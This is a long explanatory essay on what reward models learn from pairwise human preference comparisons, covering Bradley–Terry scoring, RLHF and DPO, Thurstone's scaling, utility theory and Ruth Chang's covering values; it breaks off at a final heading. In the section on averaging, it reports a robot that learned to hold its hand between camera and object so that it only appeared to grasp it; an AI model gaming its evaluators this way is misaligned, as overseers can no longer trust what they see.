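# What reward models learn from pairwise human preference comparisons

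## How pairwise comparisons become a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, or another AI output, and returns a single number called a score. A higher score is meant to indicate a better output. Developers train reward models on pairwise comparisons, in which a person, called an annotator, sees two outputs for the same prompt (the request that a user types in) and chooses one. After training, the reward model can score any number of outputs that no annotator has seen, and developers use those scores to train the language model that the public talks to.

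The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes it in two steps. Developers first train a reward model on the pooled choices of many crowdworkers, then adjust the language model so that its outputs receive higher scores. Researchers used early versions of the method to train artificial agents to perform control tasks. In 2019 researchers applied it to language models and had annotators choose from batches of four texts. A 2020 project on summaries used two texts instead of four, and by 2022 developers were using the same method to produce general question-answering systems and chatbots.

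### Two outputs, one choice

Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course that accompanies his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), includes a sample comparison. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One output attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering and adds that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes it to the way light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first. The record contains the prompt, both outputs and a mark showing which one was chosen, but not the reason for the choice.

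Developers rely on annotators because they cannot write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert adds, in the textbook chapter *Preference Data*, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Someone who could never have written the sentence about Rayleigh scattering may still recognise it as the better of the two. This explains why developers ask annotators to judge answers as well as write them, but not why they ask for a choice between two answers rather than a mark out of five for each.

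Scoring outputs individually requires annotators to use a scale consistently. An annotator who gives a correct but plain sentence about Paris a 4 needs some idea of what would have earned a 3 or a 5, and has to apply that standard consistently over hundreds of items. Another annotator may be stricter, so when developers pool the scores, differences in severity mix with differences in quality. Choosing between two outputs avoids this problem because a strict annotator and a lenient one can agree on which is better even when they would score each output differently. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on relative judgements and keep any scores as supplementary information.

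A choice between two outputs gives limited information. Many interfaces let annotators say how strongly they prefer one output. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which ruled out ties, while other interfaces offer five points with a tie in the middle. Developers then usually reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. For Llama 2, Meta kept some of the extra information by requiring a wider gap between the two scores when annotators' preference was strong. It dropped this requirement for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it. The choice is also purely relative. As Lambert points out, both outputs may be correct, or both wrong, and a reward model can still learn from the pair.

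### From choices to scores

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose that every output has a strength p, a positive number. The probability that a judge picks A over B is then A's share of their combined strength:

P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

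A neural network naturally produces numbers that can be negative as well as positive, so developers write each strength as exp(r), that is, e raised to the power r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and the bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero between the two scores gives a probability of one half, a large positive difference gives one close to 1, and a large negative difference gives one close to 0. The probability of a choice therefore depends only on this difference.

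In the set-up that Lambert describes as the most common, the reward model is itself a language model with one extra layer, which reads the network's internal state at the end of the text and outputs a single number. Developers run both outputs of a comparison through it, take the gap between the two scores and compute a loss, a measure of how badly the network did on that comparison:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

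The loss is close to zero when the chosen output scores far above the rejected one, and large when the order is reversed. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over the dataset. Developers typically go through the data only once, because further passes tend to overfit the network to chance features of the particular comparisons.

For example, if annotators choose output A over output B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and A scores ln 3, about 1.10, above B, because σ(ln 3) = 0.75. If they choose B over output C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and B scores ln 1.5, about 0.41, above C. The gaps add, so A scores ln 4.5, about 1.50, above C. The model therefore predicts that annotators would choose A over C about 82% of the time (4.5/5.5), even though no one has compared the two.

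Because annotators chose B 25% of the time, training doesn't push A's score as high as it will go. The average loss on the pair is about 0.69 with no gap between the scores and about 0.56 with a gap of ln 3. With a gap of 3, which amounts to predicting A 95% of the time, the average loss rises to about 0.80, because the loss on each choice of B is then just over 3. The loss is lowest when the predicted frequency equals the observed one, so the size of the gap reflects how often annotators chose A over B, not necessarily how much better they thought A was.

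Real datasets seldom contain hundreds of judgements of one pair, so the network has to estimate such frequencies from choices between similar texts. The 82% also depends on the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert calls "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and real annotators' choices may not fit it.

The comparisons fix the gaps between scores. They leave the zero point open. Give C a score of 0, and the other two follow. Now add 10 to everything:

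| Output | Score | Score plus 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.50 | 11.50 |
| B | 0.41 | 10.41 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

The gaps between scores are the same in both columns, so the predicted probabilities and losses are the same too, and more data would not help to choose between the columns. Because the two outputs in a comparison always answer the same prompt, the scores for each prompt can also shift by a different amount. Adding 10 to the score of every explanation of the sky and subtracting 40 from the score of every poem would not change the fit to the data. A score of 11.50 on its own therefore doesn't show that an output is good, since it might belong to the least bad of three wrong answers.

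### From scores to a trained language model

The simplest way to use the finished reward model is to have a language model write several answers to each prompt, then train it on the highest-scoring ones. In full RLHF, the reward model scores the language model's answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers add a penalty by maximising the average score minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. If β is too small, the penalty is weak and the language model can drift a long way from its starting point as training raises its score.

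This trade-off has an exact solution, which Lambert's *Lecture 6* derives step by step. The best new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability times exp(score/β). Suppose the language model at first produces each of the three outputs a third of the time. With β equal to 1, it ends up producing A 64% of the time, B 21% and C 14%. The odds of A over B are then 3 to 1, the same as among annotators. With β equal to one half, the figures are 86%, 10% and 4%, and the language model favors A over B by about 9 to 1, much more strongly than the 75% majority of annotators did. Adding 10 to every score multiplies all three products of old probability and exp(score/β) by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one, so the arbitrary zero point of the scores does no harm at this stage either.

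Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, rearranges the same formula so that an output's score is how much more probable training has made it, relative to the starting model. Developers put this score into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model directly on the chosen and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model. DPO still relies on the comparisons and on the assumption about how choices relate to scores, so questions about what the comparisons measure apply to it too. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and lists Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, among the systems that used it or a variant.

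### Where people still make the comparisons

For mathematics and much of programming, developers can check an answer or run a test and use the result as the reward. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that developers use preferences when no right answer exists, such as when judging which of two poems is better or which of two tones is kinder. Comparisons can even be generated by a program. For example, a developer can ask a language model to describe the ocean in lower case, ask it again without that condition, and use a few lines of code to label the lower-case output as the chosen one.

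AI judges now do much of the comparing that no program can do. A judge is a language model that picks the better of two outputs, often by a written principle, as in the Constitutional AI method that Anthropic published in 2022. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, reports that AI feedback eventually became the default. He estimates that a human preference costs one to ten dollars or more and an AI preference less than a cent, which was an obvious attraction. But he says leading laboratories still treat human preference data as an advantage that is hard for competitors to copy. He also repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human choices have high noise and low bias, and AI choices the reverse. For example, language models acting as judges tend to favour text that they wrote themselves. In some of the later research he cites, the best results come from sending the hard cases to people and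 most of the rest to AI. How much of each kind of data goes into the newest models is not public, so Lambert's claim about the leading laboratories is a practitioner's judgment of a closed industry rather than a measurement.

Another replacement is the rubric, a written list of criteria by which a judge scores each output. For a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, the rubric might require exactly five objects, each from a different culture, and engaging prose. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision in fields where nobody can verify the answer. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) combines them. One model writes a rubric for each prompt, and a second model uses it to score the outputs one at a time. Training rewards the rubric writer when, in a pair with a known preference, the preferred output scores higher, so the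 comparisons still determine which rubrics count as good even though they no longer produce the scores.

Human comparisons are also used to train AI judges. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) uses HelpSteer3-Preference, an open Nvidia dataset in which people chose between two responses, along with short human-written explanations of the choices. After ties and multilingual items were removed, about 35% of the remaining rows were exact duplicates, and some 918 of the 1,553 distinct validation examples also appeared in the training data. Lambert counts the HelpSteer series as the largest recent source of human preference data released for models, so counting rows overstates how many distinct human choices are publicly available.

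The original recipe is still in use. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (October 2026) trains a reward model with a single numerical output and the standard Bradley–Terry loss to predict which of two websites people prefer, adding a trace of interactions with each site to the input. Its reason for training one is that a reward model with enough data from the field in question can be more accurate and cheaper to run than an off-the-shelf AI judge, which needs no training. Human comparison has also become a business outside training. According to Lambert, Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two AI systems, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, roughly eight months after it began selling comparative testing to companies.

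### What "what it learns" can mean

People often say that a reward model learns human preferences. This can refer to what its designers wanted it to learn, what it would learn from the data, or what the trained network responds to. A claim that is true of one of these may be false of another.

The intended target is what the designers want the scores to measure, and sometimes they write it down. In 2022, OpenAI released the instructions it had given the annotators of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The instructions included pages of guidance on ranking outputs by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were.

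The fitted target is the score function that training would reach with unlimited data of the kind collected. In the example with three outputs, it places A 1.10 above B because annotators chose A three times in four, regardless of what the designers wanted. If annotators skim the instructions, or follow their own taste where the instructions don't cover a case, the fitted target reflects that too. Outsiders are unlikely to find out how far it is from the intended target. Lambert notes that companies keep the process closed, so nobody else can check whether a trained model reflects the instructions its annotators received.

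The represented content of a trained reward model is what its scores are about, if they are about anything. The sentence about Rayleigh scattering is more accurate than its rival, but it is also more technical, more formal and slightly longer. A network that responded to any one of these features would get that comparison right, and only outputs that have some of these features without the others would show which one it had learned. Lambert and colleagues prefer the name "reward model" because it fits how these networks are used, as something to optimise against, better than a name suggesting that they accurately represent human values. Scores could be useful in that role without being about anything in particular.

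The intended target may itself be unclear. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different AI system, and asks which is better. One is in neat rhyming couplets, while the other rhymes loosely and plays on the fish's three-second memory. The philosopher Ruth Chang uses the term "covering value" for the respect in which someone compares two things, such as "goodness as a summary". The request for a short poem about a goldfish supplies no obvious covering value beyond "goodness as a poem", which leaves open how much neat rhyme should count against wit. The annotator still picks one poem, and the loss function treats that choice the same way as the choice in the Rayleigh scattering comparison.

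When an annotator clicks on the better of two poems, the click may simply report a preference the annotator already had. Lambert and colleagues list the existence of human preferences and goals as the first assumption behind the whole method. Others would say that the click means little until someone specifies what the poems are to be compared as. Collecting and combining many clicks might also create the standard, in which case there is no earlier fact for the scores to match. Or the merits of the two poems may not fit on any common scale, leaving nothing determinate to learn, however many people vote. The same records, formula and loss are compatible with all of these answers, so they leave open what, if anything, determines what a reward model's scores measure.

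## The view that comparisons measure preferences people already have

If a click on one of the goldfish poems records a preference the annotator already had, then a reward model is a kind of measuring instrument, and its scores can be right or wrong, like a thermometer reading. Psychologists and economists developed this account long before anyone trained a language model, and much of the best case for it comes from their work.

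### Thurstone's scale

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), asked how to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. He supposed that a person's inner response to a specimen varies from one viewing to the next. Someone comparing two specimens picks whichever produces the stronger response at that moment, so the specimen that usually seems better will sometimes lose.

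Thurstone used this variation to build a scale. In the simplest version of his law, the responses to each specimen form a bell curve around their most common value, all the curves have the same width, and the response to one specimen does not affect the response to the other. The distance between two specimens is then

S(A) − S(B) = √2 × z

Here z is the share of choices that went to A, converted into standard deviations on the normal curve, and the unit of distance is the width of one curve. If a judge picks A over B 75% of the time, z is 0.67 and the distance is 0.95. If the judge picks B over C 60% of the time, the distance is 0.36. The distance from A to C is the sum, 1.31, so the law predicts that the judge will pick A over C 82% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model also gives 82%, because it differs from this version of Thurstone's law only in using a logistic curve instead of a normal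 one.

Noise in a judge's choices can obscure preferences, but it also makes it possible to estimate their strength. A judge who picked A over B every time would reveal the order of the two responses but no finite distance between them.

The prediction about A and C could also have been wrong, so the scale can be tested. Thurstone later called his unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but stressed that the law allows formal checks of internal consistency. If a few scale values predict many separate choice frequencies, that is some reason to think the judge's choices have a common source.

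Thurstone himself did not claim that comparisons measure existing preferences, so anyone who uses his law to argue for this view has to add that claim. His first requirement was that the experimenter specify what the judge is comparing, such as weight, greyness or excellence. He also called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and refused to assume that it already existed.

### From weights to preferences

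Thurstone soon applied the law to preferences. For *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), he gave 239 Chicago undergraduates every pairing of 21 nationalities and races and asked them to underline the one in each pair they would rather associate with, even if the choice was difficult. He calculated a scale value for each group and used these values to predict the proportion of students who preferred one group to the other in each of the 210 pairs. The predictions were off by three percentage points on average. He had also repeated 21 of the pairs in the questionnaire, and the proportions differed by about two points on average between the first and second time, so some of the error came from students answering inconsistently.

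A balance can settle which of two cylinders is heavier, but whom a student would rather associate with depends on the student. Thurstone listed prejudice, religion and unequal familiarity among the influences on the answers. The question didn't specify which qualities should count or how much. A single scale still predicted the choices well, which gives some support to the view that designers can leave the standard of comparison unstated.

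However, Thurstone computed the scale from the whole group's proportions, so it may not describe any individual student. The scale fit worst for comparisons involving Jews, with an average error of six points. About 15% of the students were Jewish and prejudice was common among the rest, so Thurstone suspected that attitudes toward Jews might have clustered around two values instead of one.

### Utility and random choice

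Economists usually start with preferences and ask when numbers can represent them. *The New Science of Pleasure* (McFadden, 2013) gives a standard set of conditions. Preferences must be complete, meaning that of any two options, the person regards at least one as no worse than the other. They must be transitive, meaning that if someone ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, they also rank A at least as high as C. And they must be continuous, meaning that the ranking does not jump when the options change by tiny amounts. If these conditions hold, a utility function can assign higher numbers to preferred options. The traditional theory also requires that a person's tastes not depend on the opportunities available or on the choices the person makes, which means that the preferences exist before the person chooses.

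These conditions fix only the order of the options. Reinforcement learning maximises an average score, so the sizes of the gaps matter too. They determine, for example, whether a reliably decent answer beats an even chance of a brilliant one or a terrible one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to obtain meaningful gaps from preferences between lotteries. Their main added condition is that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery must not reverse their order. Lambert says the theorem justifies constructing reward functions in theory, but he doubts that its assumptions hold for RLHF. Annotators don't usually compare lotteries, so the theorem doesn't show that their choice frequencies measure strength of preference.

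Random utility theory adds noise to the economists' picture. Each option has a fixed utility r and a random part ε, and the person picks whichever has the larger total:

P(A over B) = P(ε(B) − ε(A) < r(A) − r(B))

If the random parts are independent and follow normal curves of equal width, the model is the simplest version of Thurstone's law. If they follow a Gumbel distribution instead, their difference follows a logistic curve, and the model becomes Bradley–Terry. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces a line from McFadden's 1974 choice model to DPO.

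The random part can represent variation in one person's responses or differences in taste between people. Thurstone began with the first. In Access Magazine, McFadden recalls his work and describes the second, a distribution of tastes across people, who switch from one alternative to another at different points. A 75% share for A might mean that everyone leans towards A but wavers, or that three quarters of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. Averaging reveals what each person prefers only if they all waver around the same preference; otherwise, some of the apparent noise comes from differences in taste.

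Psychologists also doubted the assumption that people already have preferences to measure. *Probabilising the consumer* (Lenfant, 2018), a history of these models, cites George Katona's 1953 complaint that defenders of utility theory could explain away any contrary result as a change of tastes. Thurstone's consistency checks are a partial answer, since students are unlikely to change their tastes much while filling in one questionnaire.

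### The backflip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot, called Hopper, to do backflips (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). They showed a person pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and used the person's choices to update the reward model while the robot was still training. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and repeat.

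Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, a short formula that combined backward rotation with height and other quantities. The robot did flip, but much less elegantly than the one trained on human comparisons. People could roughly define a backflip, but they could recognise qualities of a good one that their definition left out.

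The experiment is weaker evidence that nobody has to name a standard. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, looking for a backflip and choosing the clip that came closer to one. For the standard robotics tasks, contractors received a description of one or two sentences. In one task, with a simulated four-legged robot, they were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. Their comparisons trained the robot better than artificial ones generated from the task's true reward, apparently because of that instruction.

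Those standard tasks also show how well the method works when a reward function definitely exists. Robots trained on 700 comparisons generated from the true reward performed almost as well as robots trained directly on that reward, and human comparisons were typically only slightly less effective. If people have something like a reward function, comparisons can convey much of it, but the experiments don't show whether people have one for poems.

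### The hidden reward function

Researchers on value learning, which aims to have machines work out what people want, had already built such a function into their methods. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, a program observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it. If a driver slows down near schools, for instance, the program may infer that the driver strongly wants to avoid endangering children. Demonstrations are not always available, however, since it is hard to show a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape how to move. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes preference learning as seeking the same "latent human reward function", but from preferences instead of behaviour.

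Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In these games, a person and a robot both aim to maximise the person's reward function, but the robot is uncertain what that function is and learns about it by observing the person. Christiano and colleagues point out that their own method fits this framework, with a person who can act only by stating preferences.

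Suppose a program starts with a 50% probability that a reader values neat rhyme and a 50% probability that they value wit. In its model, someone who values rhyme picks the rhyming poem 80% of the time, and someone who values wit picks it 30% of the time. If the reader picks the rhyming poem once, the probability that they value rhyme rises to 73% (0.8/1.1). After three such choices in a row, it reaches 95%.

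If the reader instead has no settled taste and tosses a coin each time, the program will, over many rounds, assign a probability close to 1 to the reader valuing wit, because 30% is closer to 50% than 80% is. This happens because the program's hypotheses are all about which reward function the reader has, and none allows for the reader having no reward function. A designer could add that possibility, but the existence of a hidden reward function would then be a hypothesis to test instead of an assumption.

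### The argument and its rivals

The case for leaving the standard unstated can be put as follows:

1. A person's preferences already place the outputs on a single scale.
2. Each choice is a sign of where two outputs stand on that scale, though noise can reverse it.
3. The noise does not consistently favour the wrong output, so it averages out over many choices.
4. Enough choices will therefore recover the scale, and designers need not name a standard of comparison.

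This view depends heavily on the claim that a scale exists. Lambert and colleagues say RLHF also assumes that all preferences can be quantified and measured. They note that a minority of economists consider preferences too hard to measure, because people also have preferences about their own preferences, and that some behavioural economists deny that preferences exist.

Some people argue that designers can't leave the standard of comparison unnamed, because it must be fixed before texts can be compared. They can accept what Thurstone says about noise, but they object that two texts have places on a scale only as summaries or as jokes, for example. On their view, there is no single scale to recover until someone specifies the standard, called the covering value.

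On this view, people's choices are evidence of a scale of preferences they already had. But if comparing responses and aggregating the choices determines what counts as better, then the choices help create the scale and are not evidence of an earlier one.

Others deny the first step for at least some pairs, holding that hard choices leave nothing determinate to learn. If the two goldfish poems can't be placed on a common scale, an even split among annotators is not random error around equal values. The usual ways of collecting data can hide such cases, because the records look complete even when the preferences behind them are not. Thurstone told his students to guess when they couldn't decide. Christiano and colleagues let evaluators mark two clips as incomparable but left those answers out of the training data.

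Averaging also cannot remove a mistake that all the evaluators make, however steady their judgements are. OpenAI reports that a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. More evaluators watching from the same angle would have made the same mistake, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help them judge depth. The episode gives some support to the view that preferences already exist, since the evaluators could be fooled only because they wanted a real grasp. But the task also had a stated goal, so someone who thinks that the standard must come first can explain the mistake equally well.

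### Useful without being literally true

Defenders can reply that a model can be useful without being literally true. Thurstone considered the fit of his nationality scale very satisfactory, even though the data only roughly met its assumptions. McFadden calls the traditional theory of consumer choice empirically successful in a paper largely about evidence against it. Rawat is more cautious but thinks RLHF can produce useful policies, even though comparisons only partly identify the reward and the result depends on how developers combine people's choices.

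Some failures call for a better model of preferences instead of a new theory of what preferences are. *Preference Transformer (2023)* describes training Hopper to do double backflips from 300 comparisons. A reward function that scored each moment separately failed, because the number of rotations depends on what happened earlier. One that took earlier movement into account succeeded. The evaluators' preference for two rotations was clear enough, but the first reward function was too limited to represent it.

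Defenders of this view must therefore hold that people's preferences existed before the comparisons, but they don't have to assume a logistic curve, equal amounts of noise or a single taste shared by everyone. The model's usefulness does little to show that the preferences came first, since Thurstone predicted his students' choices to within three points on average with a method that didn't assume the scale already existed.

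## The view that the standard of comparison must be fixed first

Thurstone treated specifying what the judges were to compare as part of setting up a measurement. Ruth Chang makes the stronger claim that two things can be compared only in some respect, so without one, a judge has nothing to get right or wrong.

### Better in what respect?

Chang's introduction to *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997) argues that "better than" relates three things: two items and a value with respect to which one is better than the other. For example, philosophy may be better than pushpin, a children's game, for gaining understanding, but worse for relaxing or training hand-eye coordination. Someone who says that philosophy is simply better, without accepting one of these readings or offering another, has not made a claim that anyone could assess.

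Chang argues mainly by analogy. One rod can be greater than another in length, mass or conductivity, but it can't simply be greater, and she thinks "better" works the same way. The requirement to name a respect is easy to meet, because she counts as a value any consideration that allows a meaningful evaluative comparison, including cruelty, efficiency and being pleasing to one's grandmother. People who call chalk and cheese incomparable usually just haven't named a respect; cheese is clearly better as a housewarming gift, for example.

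The value must also apply to the items, or "cover" them, hence the name "covering value." Nobody can rank fried eggs and the number nine by how beautiful they sound. Chang doesn't call them incomparable in that respect, because the question doesn't apply to them. An annotator asked to pick the kinder of two sorting programs would be in a similar position. The form would still require a choice, and the resulting record would look like any other.

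People who think that preferences come first will object that someone can simply prefer one thing to another. Chang (1997) answers with a choice of holidays in her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason*. Suppose she prefers skiing to hiking because it is more fun, hiking to visiting the Bahamas because it costs less, and visiting the Bahamas to skiing because the islands are more exotic. These preferences seem circular, but they are not inconsistent, because each is in a different respect. Only preferences in the same respect can be consistent or inconsistent in this way.

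The Bradley–Terry model does not account for the respect in which options are compared. Suppose someone makes each of these three choices 75% of the time. From the first two, the model predicts that they will choose skiing over the Bahamas 90% of the time, because it multiplies two odds of 3 to 1 to get 9 to 1, but they do so only 25% of the time. Given equal data on all three pairs, the model fits best when all three holidays have the same score. It then predicts an even split for every pair, as if someone with clear views about pleasure, cost and novelty had no preferences.

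Defenders of existing preferences can reply that a real holidaymaker weighs the three considerations and arrives at an overall preference. Chang agrees that people compare things "all things considered", but denies that the phrase names a value. It may stand for philosophical talent when people compare candidates for a philosophy post, but it will stand for something else when they compare desserts. She calls such phrases schematic considerations, meaning placeholders for whichever values matter in the situation. An interface that asks only "Which response is better overall?" uses such a placeholder, and the question has no content until the prompt, the instructions or the annotator supplies the values.

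Not everyone will accept the analogy with rods. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought that goodness was a simple property, and someone who agrees with him can say, without first fixing a standard of comparison, that a world with less pain is better. This objection has little bearing on reward models, since hardly anyone would claim that a summary is good in Moore's sense.

### A good what?

Peter Geach attacked Moore's idea in his 1956 article "Good and Evil" by looking at how adjectives work. A red car is both red and a car, but a small elephant is small only for an elephant. Geach argued that "good" works like "small", so something can be good only as a particular kind of thing, such as a knife or a doctor, and the noun determines which standard applies.

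Judith Jarvis Thomson reached a similar conclusion in the 1990s. She argued that things are good only in some way, so they can be better only in some way. Chang lists Thomson's five ways of being better as being useful, skilful, enjoyable, beneficial and morally good, and thinks they may be a helpful way to group covering values. Chang leaves open whether her own argument rules out simple goodness. It doesn't have to, because a claim about "better" can be true whatever "good" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* names Thomson and Chang among those who think a comparison makes no sense unless someone specifies the respect in which things are being compared.

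Geach's point is useful for reward models because the request often supplies the noun that sets the standard. A user who asks for a summary wants a good summary, and even an excellent sonnet would be a bad one. But developers want one network to score summaries, sonnets and medical advice, and the only noun that fits them all is something like "output". Geach thought words such as "thing" and "event" were too empty to set a standard, and "output" seems too empty as well.

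### Values without names

Sometimes people compare things in a respect they have no word for. Chang imagines someone who can either donate a Christmas bonus to feed starving children in a distant country or invest it for retirement. The donation has great moral merit and the investment has great prudential merit, but it is hard to name the respect in which the two compete.

Chang starts with an easier case. Saving a stranger from severe physical and emotional trauma is better than saving oneself a small inconvenience, and it is better when morality and prudence are both taken into account, not only morally. Chang argues that this judgement would make no sense unless some value had morality and prudence as parts. She concludes that the value exists, even though its only names are placeholders such as "better, all things considered". She calls this method the nominal-notable test because it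 compares an outstanding example of one quality with a very poor example of another.

Some pairs fail the test, such as a book and a piece of clothing judged only on literary and sartorial merit. It makes no sense to say that *War and Peace* is better overall than a pair of seersucker bell-bottoms. Someone choosing between a handsome copy of *Pride and Prejudice* and an elegant scarf as a birthday present might still ask which is intrinsically better. Chang thinks this is the wrong question, and that the giver should perhaps ask what the friend would like.

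The test can also be tried on AI outputs. Suppose a man asks an AI system how long his father is likely to live with pancreatic cancer that has spread to the liver. Answer A says that most people with this diagnosis live for less than a year, even with treatment. Answer B says how frightening this must be, suggests questions for the oncologist and adds that many patients live for years, which is not true at this stage. A is more accurate, and most readers would probably find B kinder.

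There does seem to be a right mixture of accuracy and kindness for answering a frightened son, even though no single word describes it. Even when both qualities count, an accurate answer in slightly stiff prose is better than a tender one that recommends herbal tea instead of chemotherapy. A sceptic could say this shows only that people agree about extreme cases, not that a single value underlies the ordinary ones too.

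If Chang is right about such values, designers can't always name the covering value in advance, because it may have no name. They can still indicate it with pairs whose order nobody disputes, such as the stiff answer and the herbal tea. But those pairs don't settle the order of A and B. Chang treats whether a covering value exists as a separate question from whether two particular items can be compared.

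### Who has to know the standard

The phrase "the standard must come first" can express three claims:

1. Some covering value must exist, or the comparison has no content.
2. The annotator must grasp that value.
3. The designer must state it before anyone compares anything.

Chang's argument supports the claim that a covering value must exist, but it doesn't directly support the claim that designers must state one, since she says the covering value is often implicit. An annotator who reads the two goldfish poems may compare them as jokes for a child even if no one has mentioned jokes or children.

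The argument supports only the claim that an annotator who judges one answer better must be judging it in some respect. They may be unable to name that respect, and it may not be the one the designer had in mind, so they need not fully grasp the designer's standard. Nor does a click prove that they compared the answers in the intended respect. Chang describes a judge at a piano competition who has to give first prize to Anastice or Beatrice for musical talent. If the judge can't compare their talent, they may decide on delightful phrasing instead, or on effort, or on pleasing the sponsor, who is Anastice's uncle. The decision may even be justified, but it doesn't show that the pianists were comparable in talent.

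Chang says that people often switch values like this when they lack the facts they need. Someone who can't tell whether they would enjoy Bach played on wine glasses may choose between that concert and a Hitchcock film by novelty instead. An annotator with no medical training could likewise pick whichever of the two answers about cancer reads better, and the record would look the same as a judgement of accuracy.

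The case for stating the standard beforehand is therefore practical, and it is strongest when developers pool many people's choices. Suppose that 80% of annotators would choose A if asked which answer is more accurate, and 30% would choose A if asked which is kinder. The designer asks only which is better, so some annotators think of accuracy and the rest think of kindness. In the Bradley–Terry model, the scores then depend on how many do which:

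| Annotators thinking of accuracy | Share choosing A | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 70% | 65% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 |

People's judgments of how accurate and how kind each answer is stay the same from the top row to the bottom, but the fitted target moves from a clear lead for A to a clear lead for B. A gap of 0.20 would normally suggest that the answers are nearly equal, but here they differ greatly in both accuracy and kindness.

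Defenders of existing preferences can accept the table and say that 55% correctly describes which reply people choose when nobody tells them what to look for. A developer might want to know this, but it is an odd basis for deciding what to tell the son, because a different group of annotators with the same opinions about accuracy and kindness could reverse the order.

### Proxies and small systems

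Chang applied her ideas to AI in a talk at Oxford in February 2025. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that Chang described two mistaken assumptions about human values in the design of AI. The first concerns what she calls the covering problem, which is how to get an AI system to cover all the purposes people design it for, and only those. She thinks designers usually rely on a proxy, a feature that a machine can detect without making a value judgement, and assume that pursuing it will achieve the value they care about in a wide range of circumstances. For example, a hiring program might look for applicants whose CVs resemble those of existing staff, and so mark down good candidates merely because they are demographically different.

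Cheng says Chang has reasons from the theory of value for thinking that such proxies can't work across different circumstances, but he doesn't explain them. One likely reason, found in her thesis, is that qualities interact. Chang imagines giving Kant's originality to Fichte, whom she rates as a so-so philosopher without it. Fichte would improve spectacularly, whereas Kant gains less from the same originality because he would be rather good without it. More of a quality is also not always better. Counting sympathetic phrases might correctly identify the kinder of two brusque answers to the son, but then favour an answer so full of sympathy that he never finds the information he asked for.

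This is a good objection to any formula that gives each feature a fixed weight, but a weaker one to reward models, because a neural network processes the whole text and can score the same sentence differently in different contexts. The annotator's choice also differs from a matching CV, because picking the kinder answer is a value judgement. But the network receives only the click and has to find features of the text that predict clicks, and those features could still be proxies in Chang's sense. She includes RLHF among the "ad hoc guardrails" she expects to fail.

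She would like designers to build AI that processes evaluative facts directly and mostly avoids proxies. She thinks each such system would have to be small and dedicated to a distinct normative problem instead of a practical task. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project in which she and her colleagues are building simplified "toy" versions. In recruitment, for example, the program would flag a hard choice and prompt the hiring committee to say which values matter in that situation. The committee's answer would shape both that decision and the program's later ones.

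Chang's proposal deals with part of the medical example. One system could score the answers for accuracy and put A first, while another scored them for kindness and put B first, and each score would have a clear meaning. But the son still needs a single reply. If what to tell a frightened relative counts as one normative problem, a single system has to handle both qualities, and someone must again decide how much each should count. If accuracy and kindness are separate problems, someone or something outside the two systems has to decide between them. Chang would have a person do this in hard cases, which is feasible for a hiring committee but much less so for a chatbot that answers strangers at all hours.

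Neither Cheng nor the Faculty of Law explains how a machine could process an evaluative fact without relying on some measurable sign of it, so the proposal is still more of a research programme than a design. Chang is no more optimistic about the alternative than before. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, quotes her as saying that AI will "definitely" be misaligned if development continues as it is.

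### The standards of a role

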